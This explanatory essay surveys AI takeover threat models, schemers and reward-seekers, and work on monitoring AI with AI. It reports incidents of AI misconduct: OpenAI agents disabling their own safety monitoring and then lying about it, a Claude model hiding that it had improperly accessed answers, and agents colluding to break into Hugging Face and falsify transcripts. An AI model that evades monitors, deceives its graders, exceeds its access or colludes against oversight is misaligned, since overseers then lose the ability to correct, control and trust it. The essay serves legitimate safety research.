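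Five of the threat models fall into the same category, in which both technical causes lead to a system that seeks power: Carlsmith's, the second part of Christiano's "What failure looks like", and models by Cotra, Ngo and Shah. The team's own consensus model also belongs there, which is a large part of why the team thought that researchers agree more than they seem to.

But the team deliberately focused on threat models in which the main source of risk is technical rather than poor human decisions about how to use AI. The classification therefore largely omits three of Martin and Clarke's four characteristics: human decisions, competitive pressure and the capability needed to win. Two threat models in the same category can still depend on people acting in quite different ways.

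The team criticised Christiano's story for not specifying which systems people would automate or how those systems would go wrong, and asked why people wouldn't at least keep military decisions in human hands. It praised Cotra for being very clear about assumptions. Cotra's model assumes that companies race to build powerful AI, that training with human feedback on many tasks is enough to produce it, and that companies take only basic precautions against takeover. Someone who expects companies to take stronger precautions can reject Cotra's conclusion without disputing anything about how neural networks learn.

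Researchers also disagree about how to apply the categories. DeepMind's team put a threat model by Michael Cohen and colleagues under specification gaming, but *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, another attempt to classify the same literature, places it closer to goal misgeneralisation.

A more serious objection is that the consensus model assumes more than it needs to. One critic argued that training on human feedback already rewards answers that fool people, so a disaster does not require an AI that plans its deceptions in order to gain power. A member of the team replied that a detail is worth adding if it holds in most of the likely scenarios and suggests what to work on, and guessed that catastrophes with explicit deception were about 20 times as likely as ones without it. If the critic is right, catching AI systems that knowingly deceive people would leave much of the danger in place.

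### What the authors of AI 2027 have revised

Press coverage has mostly focused on the forecast dates. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top human experts at nearly everything was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and by early 2026 it had moved to about 2030. After several newspapers reported the delay, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said the coverage contained substantial errors.

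The forecasts then became shorter. They predict when AI will reach a milestone called the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the forecasts slightly shorter again. It estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75% of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

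A change of date can leave every step of the plot intact. Some of the other revisions matter more for what the story assumes.

One assumption in AI 2027 is that a single company, OpenBrain, has a clear lead. Lifland told AXRP that he and his coauthors wrote it this way because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when they started in early 2024. They now think a close race is more likely. A close race adds competitive pressure but weakens Agent-4's position, because people could switch to another company's AI or use it to look for rogue systems. Lifland suspected that a government would still end up trusting one company's AI above the others, but he was not sure. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a separate scenario by Steven Veld in which superhuman AI systems compete for control.

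Lifland's median forecast for the time from automated coder to superintelligence was also longer than in the story, at two years rather than about one, and he gave a 20% chance that it takes ten years or more. The August update lowered the estimated chance of very fast jumps, because the forecasting model now includes the time developers need to train new AI models before they can benefit from better software. By Martin and Clarke's reasoning, a longer transition gives AI more time to gain a strong position, but a takeover scenario must then also assume that people fail to act for longer.

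In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government has also merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a high priority by mid-2026, but Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead saw no sign of this. The race might still be close without these changes, since they put the best Chinese models only about four months behind the leader on one combined benchmark, compared with six months in the scenario.

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* found the plot unrealistically smooth. Wars, scandals and new laws will interrupt real events, and such surprises can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. So the most likely single story may end in late 2027 even though the median date for losing control is around 2030 or 2031. Lifland partly agreed. If a wild event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance of getting through 30 months without it is 0.97^30,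 or about 40%. An author who always picks the most likely next step will therefore leave out an event that would probably have happened.

### Is AI 2027 more realistic than Sable?

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, compared *AI 2027* with Sable in July 2026 and found *AI 2027* much more realistic. It relies less on a sudden jump in capability and more on a chain of improving systems, inside companies and security agencies that behave believably. Barak did not rule the scenario out, but thought it had become less likely. In his view, current models show only "bounded misalignment", meaning that their failures stay related to the task and don't serve a secret goal. He also expected warning signs if AI were heading toward such a scenario.

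Martin and Clarke's comparison suggests some caution about the word "realistic". The Sable scenario depends on one very large assumption, that an AI can hide, escape and outwit the world. *AI 2027* assumes many smaller things, including a theft, a bad vote, misplaced trust and a treaty that fails. Each of these is easier to believe than Sable's abilities, but the whole sequence can still be unlikely. Lifland put the chance of the particular goal that *AI 2027* gives its AI at perhaps 10 or 20%.

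Yudkowsky and Soares had already answered much of Barak's argument in the book and its online supplement. They divide AI development into a time before AI could kill everyone and a time after. Developers can test their safety methods only in the time before, on systems with no real chance of taking over. The methods then have to work the first time they are used on systems that do have a real chance. Yudkowsky has argued that gradual progress doesn't remove this problem, because developers still have to move from the first kind of system to the second.

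The supplement compares this to making a colleague, Bob, the dictator of a country. One could first make him mock dictator of a town, but Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can throw him out, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

Barak had responded to the comparison in an online discussion of the book. In reality, he argued, there would be many generations of Bobs, starting as interns and moving up to run a team, a town, a province and perhaps a whole country. All of them would have to seem perfectly helpful until the day people made them dictators of the world, even though the Bobs could not yet do anything else perfectly. He thought people were far more likely to see a series of growing failures, but accepted that they might explain those failures away and still end up in a very bad place.

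Barak and Yudkowsky are closer than they seem. Barak grants that AI could one day do unlimited damage if all the systems people depended on turned malicious together, and Yudkowsky's argument does not need a sudden jump. They disagree about how an AI that wants power would behave while it is too weak to win. Barak expects the tendency to seek power to grow gradually and to appear in systems that are not yet good at hiding it. The book's worry is that an AI capable enough to take over would also be capable enough to see that an early attempt is a mistake, so good behaviour up to that point would prove very little.

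## Which AI systems would turn against people?

Barak and Yudkowsky disagree about how an AI that wants power would behave while it is weak. Other researchers worry about AI that does not want power for its own sake, or does not want it at all. It might care only about its score, or do enormous damage while trying to complete the task someone gave it. It might be a type of AI that nobody has built yet. Or it might do exactly what its hostile owners ask. People would have to look for each of these in different places and watch for different signs.

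### What would make an AI choose a takeover?

Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the report on power-seeking AI, later listed what must be true of an AI for it to have good reason to try to take over the world.

Some of the conditions concern the AI's abilities. It has to be able to make plans and carry them out. It also has to know enough about the world, and consider a wide enough range of plans, for takeover to be among them. Other conditions concern its goals. It has to care about producing some result in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and help bring about that result. An AI whose only goal is to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a month.

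Carlsmith expects companies to build most of this on purpose, because an assistant that can run a business has to plan and aim at results. He thinks the older arguments are weak on the time period, because they often assume that AI will care about the entire future. Training an AI to make money over the next year doesn't obviously make it care that far ahead.

Even an AI that meets all these conditions needs a reason to prefer takeover to good behaviour. In Carlsmith's framework this depends on five things, which one can combine in a rough formula. The AI attempts a takeover if

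p × (S − C) + (1 − p) × F > B

Here p is the AI's estimate of its chance of success, S is how much it values the world after a successful takeover, and C is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over, such as lying or killing. F is how much it values the outcome of a failed attempt, and B is how much it values the best outcome it can get without attempting a takeover.

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI, a failed one is worth 0, and the AI has no qualms about the means. If it can get 80 by cooperating, it should attempt a takeover only if it puts its chance of success above 80%. If qualms reduce the value of success to 90, that threshold rises to about 89%. But if cooperation gets it only 10, a chance of just over 10% is enough.

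The classic arguments mostly leave out this calculation because they assume an AI that could take over very easily and in many ways. When a takeover is almost certain to succeed, the consequences of failure hardly matter, and an AI with many options can pick one that its inhibitions do not rule out. Even a modest goal could then be enough to motivate a takeover. In Bostrom's example, an AI told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made one.

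Carlsmith agrees that such an AI would be extremely dangerous, but thinks systems that are less sure of winning matter too. Whether those systems turn against people also depends on the other terms in the formula, over which developers have some influence. Even fairly crude training against deception might be enough to stop a system that has only a few ways to win from turning against people. Carlsmith hopes that people can use these systems to prepare for stronger ones.

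### Hidden goals and high scores

A *schemer* deliberately appears cooperative so it can pursue a different long-term goal later. Nobody gives it this goal, but training can strengthen it, as Christiano's "What failure looks like" describes. This can happen because a schemer earns as much reward as an honest system. By Carlsmith's reasoning, the schemer then waits until its chances of success are good enough.

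A scheming AI would probably do best to wait inside the company that made it, for the reasons Lifland gave about Agent-4. It could also wait in a product with millions of users, or as a copy running on outside servers. The clearest sign of a schemer would be the same aim appearing across unrelated tasks, especially when the AI has reason to think nobody could catch or correct it.

A *reward-seeker* tries to do whatever its training or grading process scores highly, even against its users' wishes. This motive could come from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader, usually a program, scores the attempts. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* explains that the model may attempt each task hundreds of times, and that training reinforces every step of the attempts that end in a right answer. Because the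 grader checks only the final answer, cheating can score as well as honest work. The article traces the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to this training method.

Reward-seekers have no reason to oppose people who score them generously. They turn against people when they can get a higher or more secure score by taking control of the scoring and of anyone who might correct it. A reward-seeker would therefore be most dangerous inside the developer's own training and testing systems. In ordinary use there may be no grader, and then nothing ties the model's behaviour to what its developers intended, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Researchers can test for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes the grader rewards and seeing whether its behaviour changes too.

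Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, regards reward-seekers as one type of "fitness-seeker", a system whose motives lead directly to whatever behaviour training selects. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that they are more likely than classic schemers and easier to defend against. This is partly because copies of the same system generally don't share a goal, since each cares only about the reward for its own current actions. Many such systems would also settle for something people could easily give them. Early on, they could still cause some of the same catastrophes as schemers. Redwood expects an enormous risk that people will lose control of these systems once they are far beyond human ability.

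Carlsmith's condition about time helps explain the difference. A model whose only goal is a high score on a one-hour task gains nothing from a takeover that takes a year, and most takeover plans would take too long to help it. This time limit protects people less as developers train AI on longer tasks and as AI gets faster.

### Overeager systems, new designs and hostile owners

Barak doubts that current models are schemers of any kind, and sees only *bounded misalignment* in them. His examples in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* are a model that follows the letter of its instructions but misses their purpose, and one that ignores limits any sensible person would respect in order to finish a task.

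If people give a system like this enough power, it can do as much harm as an enemy, though it isn't one. It could be anywhere people let AI act without much checking. Barak discusses the case of AI that does AI research. He imagines a continuous process in which each system shapes the next, and he expects misalignment to grow or shrink along the way because it would be a remarkable coincidence if it stayed exactly constant. He is optimistic that developers can make it shrink but says this remains to be seen. He is much more worried about the future than the word "bounded" might suggest. In a later post, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak wrote that on the current path people would fail to keep control of AI.

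If misalignment is bounded, clearer instructions and more monitoring should make failures rarer. They would do much less against a schemer.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects the dangerous AI to be a brain-like system rather than a language model. In "Foom and Doom" (2025), he argued that researchers will eventually find a method closer to how the human brain learns, and that this will lead to superintelligence. Language models acquire many of their habits by imitating human text, which helps explain why they often act like fairly decent people. A brain-like AI would get its motives from reinforcement learning instead. Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to design a reward that would make it care about humans, and that by default it would pursue its goals ruthlessly. He defended this view in a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of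 "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*.

Byrnes also thought that this kind of AI might go from unimpressive to superintelligent after very little further research, on modest hardware. It could therefore start in a small project that no regulator is watching. Researchers would learn nothing about it from testing existing models, and any warning would be a research result. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that language models can't reach superintelligence. They have kept improving, and Barak mentions an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, with a 125-page summary of its reasoning. But we can't infer from this how a different design would behave if someone found one.

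Finally, an AI with no goals of its own can still act against people if it serves hostile ones. They might run it on their own machines, or a government might use it to seize power. Such a system could pass every test for hidden goals. The evidence would be in its users' requests, so someone has to be able to see them.

One proposed defence against AI-assisted coups is to train AI to refuse to help. Barak argues that this can't be the main defence, partly because a model in a classified facility has too little information about the outside world to tell whether it is helping with a coup. He also does not want AI to have the independence it would need to stop one. A model that overrides its owners when it judges them to be wrong would alarm people who fear that AI will scheme against humans, although it would reassure those who fear dictators.

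### Does training produce reward-seekers?

When a grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave identically. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, gave models false beliefs about graders.

Researchers took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and transcripts of company meetings. One copy's documents said that graders like one way of writing a piece of code and users like another, while the other copy's documents said the reverse. If each copy writes code the way its documents say graders like, rather than the way they say users like, the model is seeking reward.

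In an earlier version of the experiment, the documents described only one party's preference. This failed because models inferred that everyone else shared it. One model that had learned to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership must want it too. Giving two parties conflicting preferences solved the problem. To check the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

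The researchers then tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that was meant to increase its abilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The snapshots' choices changed much less over the run when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the company's leadership.

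In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise after learning that graders reward finishing the task | Broke its promise after learning that graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

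Training increased the influence of o3's beliefs about the grader, but these figures do not show that it made o3 less honest overall. The late snapshot broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it had read any of the documents. Both of the early snapshot's rates fell far below their starting point, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. The method also worked on a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests in training. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

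In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The project was for a training course and covered only one model, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always have this result and that the details of the training matter.

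Several groups are trying to work out which details. Redwood Research reasons that a way of thinking becomes common in a trained model if it leads to behaviour that training selects, and if it was reasonably likely to begin with. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts, and succeeds in 60% of those but only 50% of the others. If training strengthened each kind of attempt in proportion to its success, the 20% would become

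0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 23%

after one round and about 61% after ten. A small advantage is enough, provided that it lasts. Real training is messier than this, but the principle is the same as in evolution.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the idea on small language models using the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average level of a trait. The experimenters marked some of a model's possible answers with a trait that earned no reward itself but was more common in good answers. The trait spread during training, but declined when they made it more common in bad answers. The equation tracked both changes very closely. A trait absent from all the answers could not spread, however useful it would have been.

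Variety in the training tasks may also encourage reward-seeking. Working out what the grader rewards helps on every type of task, while a trick specific to one type is useless on the others. In the simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking came to dominate if the training was diverse enough, even when it was very unlikely at the start. If real training works the same way, developers who broaden it to make their models more useful may also be making them seek reward.

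Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns this kind of argument into a general framework. The framework describes, in measurable terms, the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. Van der Weij and colleagues checked it on several training set-ups. They aim to find out which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can deal with the cause.

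Developers may already be able to counteract reward-seeking with inoculation prompting, a technique mentioned in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*. They tell the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so taking it no longer goes against their wishes. An instruction-following model can then score as well as a reward-seeking one. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy.

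### Would a skilled schemer look any different?

None of this research identifies the ultimate goal of a reward-seeking model. The goal may be a high score for its own sake, or the model may be seeking a high score to avoid correction so that it can pursue another goal later, which would make it a schemer. Højmark and colleagues count both kinds of model as reward-seeking, and their test cannot distinguish them. Reading the model's reasoning may not help either. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model whose reasoning contained so much speculation about what people wanted it to think that it could support almost any interpretation.

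Barak argues against hidden scheming on the grounds that current models can already make long, complicated plans, as the geometry result shows, yet their failures are still tied to their tasks. He acknowledges the objection that a skilled schemer would behave the same way.

This disagreement matters because developers use AI to monitor AI. If five monitors each catch half of all violations, independently of one another, together they miss only 0.5^5, or about 3%. This can work when misalignment is bounded, because hiding another model's violations would not serve a monitor's goals, and developers can even use a stronger model as the monitor. If all the models secretly share a goal, hiding violations would serve that goal, and adding more monitors would not help.

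Barak proposes monitoring models throughout training, to catch scheming before a model is good at hiding it. The records could help settle the dispute. If scheming develops gradually, they should contain clumsy attempts, and a thorough search that finds none would support Barak. A much more worrying result would be suspicious behaviour that faded as the model got better at recognising tests, with no change in training to explain it. Even a clean record would not convince someone who thinks that models acquire the wish to scheme and the skill to hide it at the same time.

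Researchers can also monitor a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of Claude Opus 4.8 in which such a monitor detected signs that the model was aware of graders in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Finding a hidden long-term goal this way would be harder, because researchers wouldn't know in advance what goal to look for.

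Another approach is to compare how models behave in tests and in real use. A schemer would probably behave better when it suspects a test. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. OpenAI's explanation is that a model's guess about the purpose of a test affects what it does. The result fits bounded misalignment better than scheming, though only for the kind of warning OpenAI studied. A reassuring result about one model also may not apply to its successor. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives this as a reason to put research on how scheming might arise ahead of tests of current models, which it makes its second priority.

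### How each camp reads the same incident

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the company said this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

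Someone who agrees with Barak would see this as a typical bounded failure, in which the agents read their instructions too broadly while trying to do a job. The denial is harder to explain that way, because it did nothing to get the job done. It fits a reward-seeker better, since a reward-seeker has learned to look good to whoever is judging it. Someone who expects schemers would point out that weaker monitoring is useful for nearly any hidden goal, and that a schemer would benefit if people attributed its behavior to excessive zeal.

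Two incidents aren't enough to choose between these readings, but a follow-up experiment might be. Developers could give the same agents a similar task in which the obstacle is harmless software rather than the monitoring. An overeager agent should treat both obstacles alike. If agents interfered with the monitoring even when doing so didn't help with the task, it would be hard to keep calling the misalignment bounded.

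Deception alone does not prove scheming. Højmark and colleagues mention a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It wrote in its reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is deliberate concealment, but the model may have had no goal beyond a good result on that one task. Showing that it was scheming would require evidence of a goal that outlasted the task.

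Apollo Research is supposed to look for that kind of evidence inside OpenAI. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo agreed in November 2026 to send six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. They are to check four claims, including that training did not encourage this kind of deception and that no model attempted it during internal use.

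By early December Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alexander Meinke, Apollo's head of research and a co-author of both the o3 study and the framework for training pressures, said OpenAI had narrowed the whole investigation to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the offer. Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with transcripts and monitors, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, considers the access insufficient and expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

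## Would AI systems side with one another, and would they fight or bargain?

The damage a hostile AI system could do depends partly on what other AI systems do. Karnofsky's argument from numbers assumes that hundreds of millions of AI workers are on the same side. If most of them worked for people instead, a hostile system would face opponents as fast and capable as itself.

### One opponent or many?

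The simplest reason to expect AI systems to side with one another is that many of them are copies of the same model. A company may run millions of copies, all with the same weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a model behaves. If training has given the model a hostile goal, every copy probably has it.

Models from rival companies have different weights, but they learn from much of the same text and go through similar training. If reinforcement learning tends to produce reward-seekers, for example, it may do so at every company that uses it. Even systems with different goals could gain from working together, because they could take control from humans and divide the world among themselves.

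Sceptics reply that AI systems may have as much to fear from one another as from people. A system gains little if another system with different goals takes over. Conspirators also have to trust each other, and any one of them could report the rest for a reward. Companies and governments will also be using AI to watch for collusion.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which twenty people can overpower a man with six bullets, but only if they coordinate. Goldstein therefore suggests building AI systems with many different designs, so that they think differently and find it harder to coordinate. He doesn't think AI systems would need a government to fight a war, though. They could start with labour strikes at companies that use AI workers, then pool money and set up schemes to protect one another.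 Loosely organised systems could also fight something like a guerrilla war.

The chance that all leading AI systems are hostile depends on whether their hostility would have a shared cause. Suppose there are five such systems, each with a 20% chance of being hostile. If those chances are independent, the chance that all five are hostile is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. If a single shared cause, such as a flaw in a training method that every company uses, determines whether they are all hostile, the chance is 20%.

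However, if the systems' chances of being hostile are independent, the chance that at least one of the five is hostile is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, compared with 20% if there is a shared cause. But people would almost always have other systems to use against a hostile one. Whether independence is an improvement depends on whether the friendly systems can stop the hostile one in time.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, but even a small chance of a shared cause makes it much more likely that all the systems are hostile. If there is a 10% chance that one cause decides whether five systems are hostile, and a 90% chance that they are independent, the chance that all five are hostile is about 2%, more than 60 times the figure for full independence.

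These calculations also assume that each system's loyalties stay fixed. But one system might contact others and recruit them, and there is now some evidence of how that can happen.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let two investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research study the break-in. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

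The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a program through one particular flaw and prove it by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. In an estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks, the flaw can't be used to break in.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But they all downloaded software through the same internal system, and an agent with an impossible task found that it could create folders there that other agents could see. On July 8 it used a folder name to ask for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting messages this way, and roughly 1,200 had taken part by July 13.

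They soon worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could have produced the right answer without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that a grader would also read their transcripts and fail anyone who had cheated. Much of what followed was an attempt to get past this check, which OpenAI did not actually have.

Hundreds of agents joined projects to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify their own transcripts, or find out how the scoring worked. One agent with a large budget left gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents invented mailboxes and a veto system, and they began signing messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. They also made many mistakes. Some ignored requests to wait, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a high-stakes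 plan.

On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents were looking for records of earlier test runs stored at Hugging Face, which might contain clues about the scorer. The next morning one of them used a malicious dataset to read files on the company's servers, and by the afternoon another could run its own code there. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before it began.

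The attack slowed early on July 12, when many of the agents stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

METR had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classify their motives, of which an agent could have several. The model found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers or strengthen the group. METR did not have time to check the classifications closely, but they fit the rest of the evidence.

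### Collusion without hostility

The break-in shows that AI agents can find one another through a channel nobody built for that purpose and divide up work without being given a plan. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved the same results. Most of the agents on the board joined the attack soon after others showed that it worked, so their decisions shouldn't be treated as independent.

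Some agents also ran experiments that risked ruining their own attempt at the test because the results would help others. They sometimes did this under pressure, and one reasoned that it should "obey collective". This is some evidence against the argument that copies of a reward-seeker won't cooperate much because each cares only about its own score. But many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag and so had little to lose. A researcher also told METR that the agents' training had included working with other agents in some cases, which may explain part of their behaviour.

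The evidence is much weaker on whether systems from rival companies would unite, because about 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. They also had similar tasks and faced the same obstacle, so they could easily agree on what to do.

The case also gives reason to doubt that AI systems will report one another. Many of the agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Yet none alerted a human, and METR found only three to six that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. Nobody had given them an easy way to report problems or a reason to use one, so they might behave differently if someone did.

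METR found no sign that the agents were hostile to humans. They were trying to pass a test. They put a lot of work into deceiving the scorer and getting around automated security checks, but very rarely reasoned about hiding from people. When one agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the veto held. The agents were indifferent to Hugging Face's rights but weren't trying to harm anyone. In a more capable system, such indifference could still do enormous damage.

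METR's investigation did not cover some of the most important questions, including whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances and how their training had led to this behaviour. The investigators also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though copies of the same model had joined the attack. They did not catch it lying, but it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. An AI guard with the same habit could fail to notice that other AIs were conspiring, even if it was not working with them.

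### Why rivals fight when a deal would be better

Even a united group of hostile AI systems might prefer a deal to a war. Most conflicts between people do not end in violence, and Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how scholars have come to see war as a failure of bargaining rather than simply a pursuit of victory. War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there should be some way to divide them that both prefer to fighting. Goldstein uses this theory to ask whether humans would go to war with AI that has roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with theirs.

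Suppose AI and humans are competing for a prize worth 1. AI has a 0.7 chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. If they fight, AI can expect to get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and humans 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Both sides would therefore rather accept any deal that gives AI between 0.6 and 0.8 of the prize than fight.

Now suppose that humans think AI has only a 0.4 chance of winning. They expect to get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war, so they will offer AI at most 0.5. AI still wants at least 0.6, and they go to war. If *p* is AI's own estimate of its chance of winning, *q* is the humans' estimate of that same chance, and *a* and *h* are what war would cost AI and humans, no deal is possible when

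*p* − *q* > *a* + *h*

In the example, the difference between the estimates is 0.3 and the combined cost is 0.2. The risk of war arises when at least one side is too optimistic. Uncertainty alone doesn't cause a war, because two sides that are equally unsure can still agree on the odds.

Goldstein thinks humans and AI are especially likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody can convert an AI's test scores into its chance of winning. Humans and AI have never fought a war, so neither side could learn from an earlier one, and the two may interpret the same evidence very differently. Each side also has a reason to bluff. Some people may never accept that AI could be anything but an obedient tool, and they would see no reason to bargain with it.

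### When the balance of power is changing

The two sides can also go to war when they agree on the odds but those odds are about to change. Suppose they divide a prize worth 1 this year and another next year, and whoever wins a war this year gets both. AI's chance of winning is 0.3 now but will be 0.9 next year. Each side again loses 0.1 by fighting.

If humans attack now, their expected value is 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3. If they wait, they can get at most the whole prize this year, which is worth 1. Next year AI will accept no less than 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which leaves humans 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to humans, so they do better by attacking, even if AI offers them the whole prize this year.

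AI would expect only 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 from that war, so it would promise humans 1.4 of the total of 2 to prevent it. But humans have no reason to believe that it will keep the promise once it is stronger. Goldstein calls this a commitment problem. AI might also see the attack coming and strike first. Goldstein's examples of attacks meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger include Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

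AI may gain power far faster than any country has. Goldstein notes that rivals can sometimes keep renegotiating when power shifts gradually, but that sudden jumps are much more dangerous. In this respect, slow AI progress is safer than fast, even if AI ends up just as powerful.

Some disputes would be hard to settle because the thing in dispute is itself a source of power, so any compromise would change the odds on which the two sides based it. For example, humans would weaken an AI in every later negotiation if they persuaded it to accept an off switch, and strengthen it if they let it improve itself a little.

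*Freeing Thucydides* (2026) is more hopeful, because AI systems may be able to construct deals that bind both sides. Even rivals with completely incompatible goals would do better to hold a lottery than to fight. In the first example, a lottery that gave AI a 70% chance of the whole prize would leave each side 0.1 better off than fighting. But humans would have to trust the AI systems that construct the deal, which is hard if those systems are also the opponent.

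If war breaks out, it may be hard to limit. Goldstein imagines that each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if neither does. If only one shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With those numbers, a side can expect to do better by showing restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show it too.

Human enemies often contain their conflicts by relying on limits that both recognise, such as sparing civilians or not using nuclear weapons. AI may have no civilians or cities for humans to avoid attacking, and its data centres may be in the middle of human cities. Goldstein suggests creating such limits deliberately, such as by giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica.

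### The case for trade

Matthew Barnett, who works at Mechanize, a start-up that makes training environments for AI, is much more optimistic about peace. An online exchange between Barnett and Wei Dai partly inspired Goldstein's paper. In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett argued that war is usually worse than trade for rational parties that have enough information and can negotiate, even if they share no values.

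Later that year, Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) proposed giving AI agents legal freedoms. An AI with the wrong goals and no rights has good reason to hide those goals and try to escape. If it could pursue them legally, it could be open about them and negotiate. The reasoning in Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* implies that an AI with better legal prospects would need a higher chance of success before it attempted a takeover.

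Salib and Goldstein (2026) developed a legal version of the idea in the *Virginia Law Review*. They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, so that humans and AI could make many small trades instead of one huge bargain. For example, an AI might gain 1 from each honest trade and 5 from cheating once, after which nobody would trade with it again. It should then stay honest as long as it expects more than five trades. Goldstein sees a serious danger of war but thinks institutions could reduce it.

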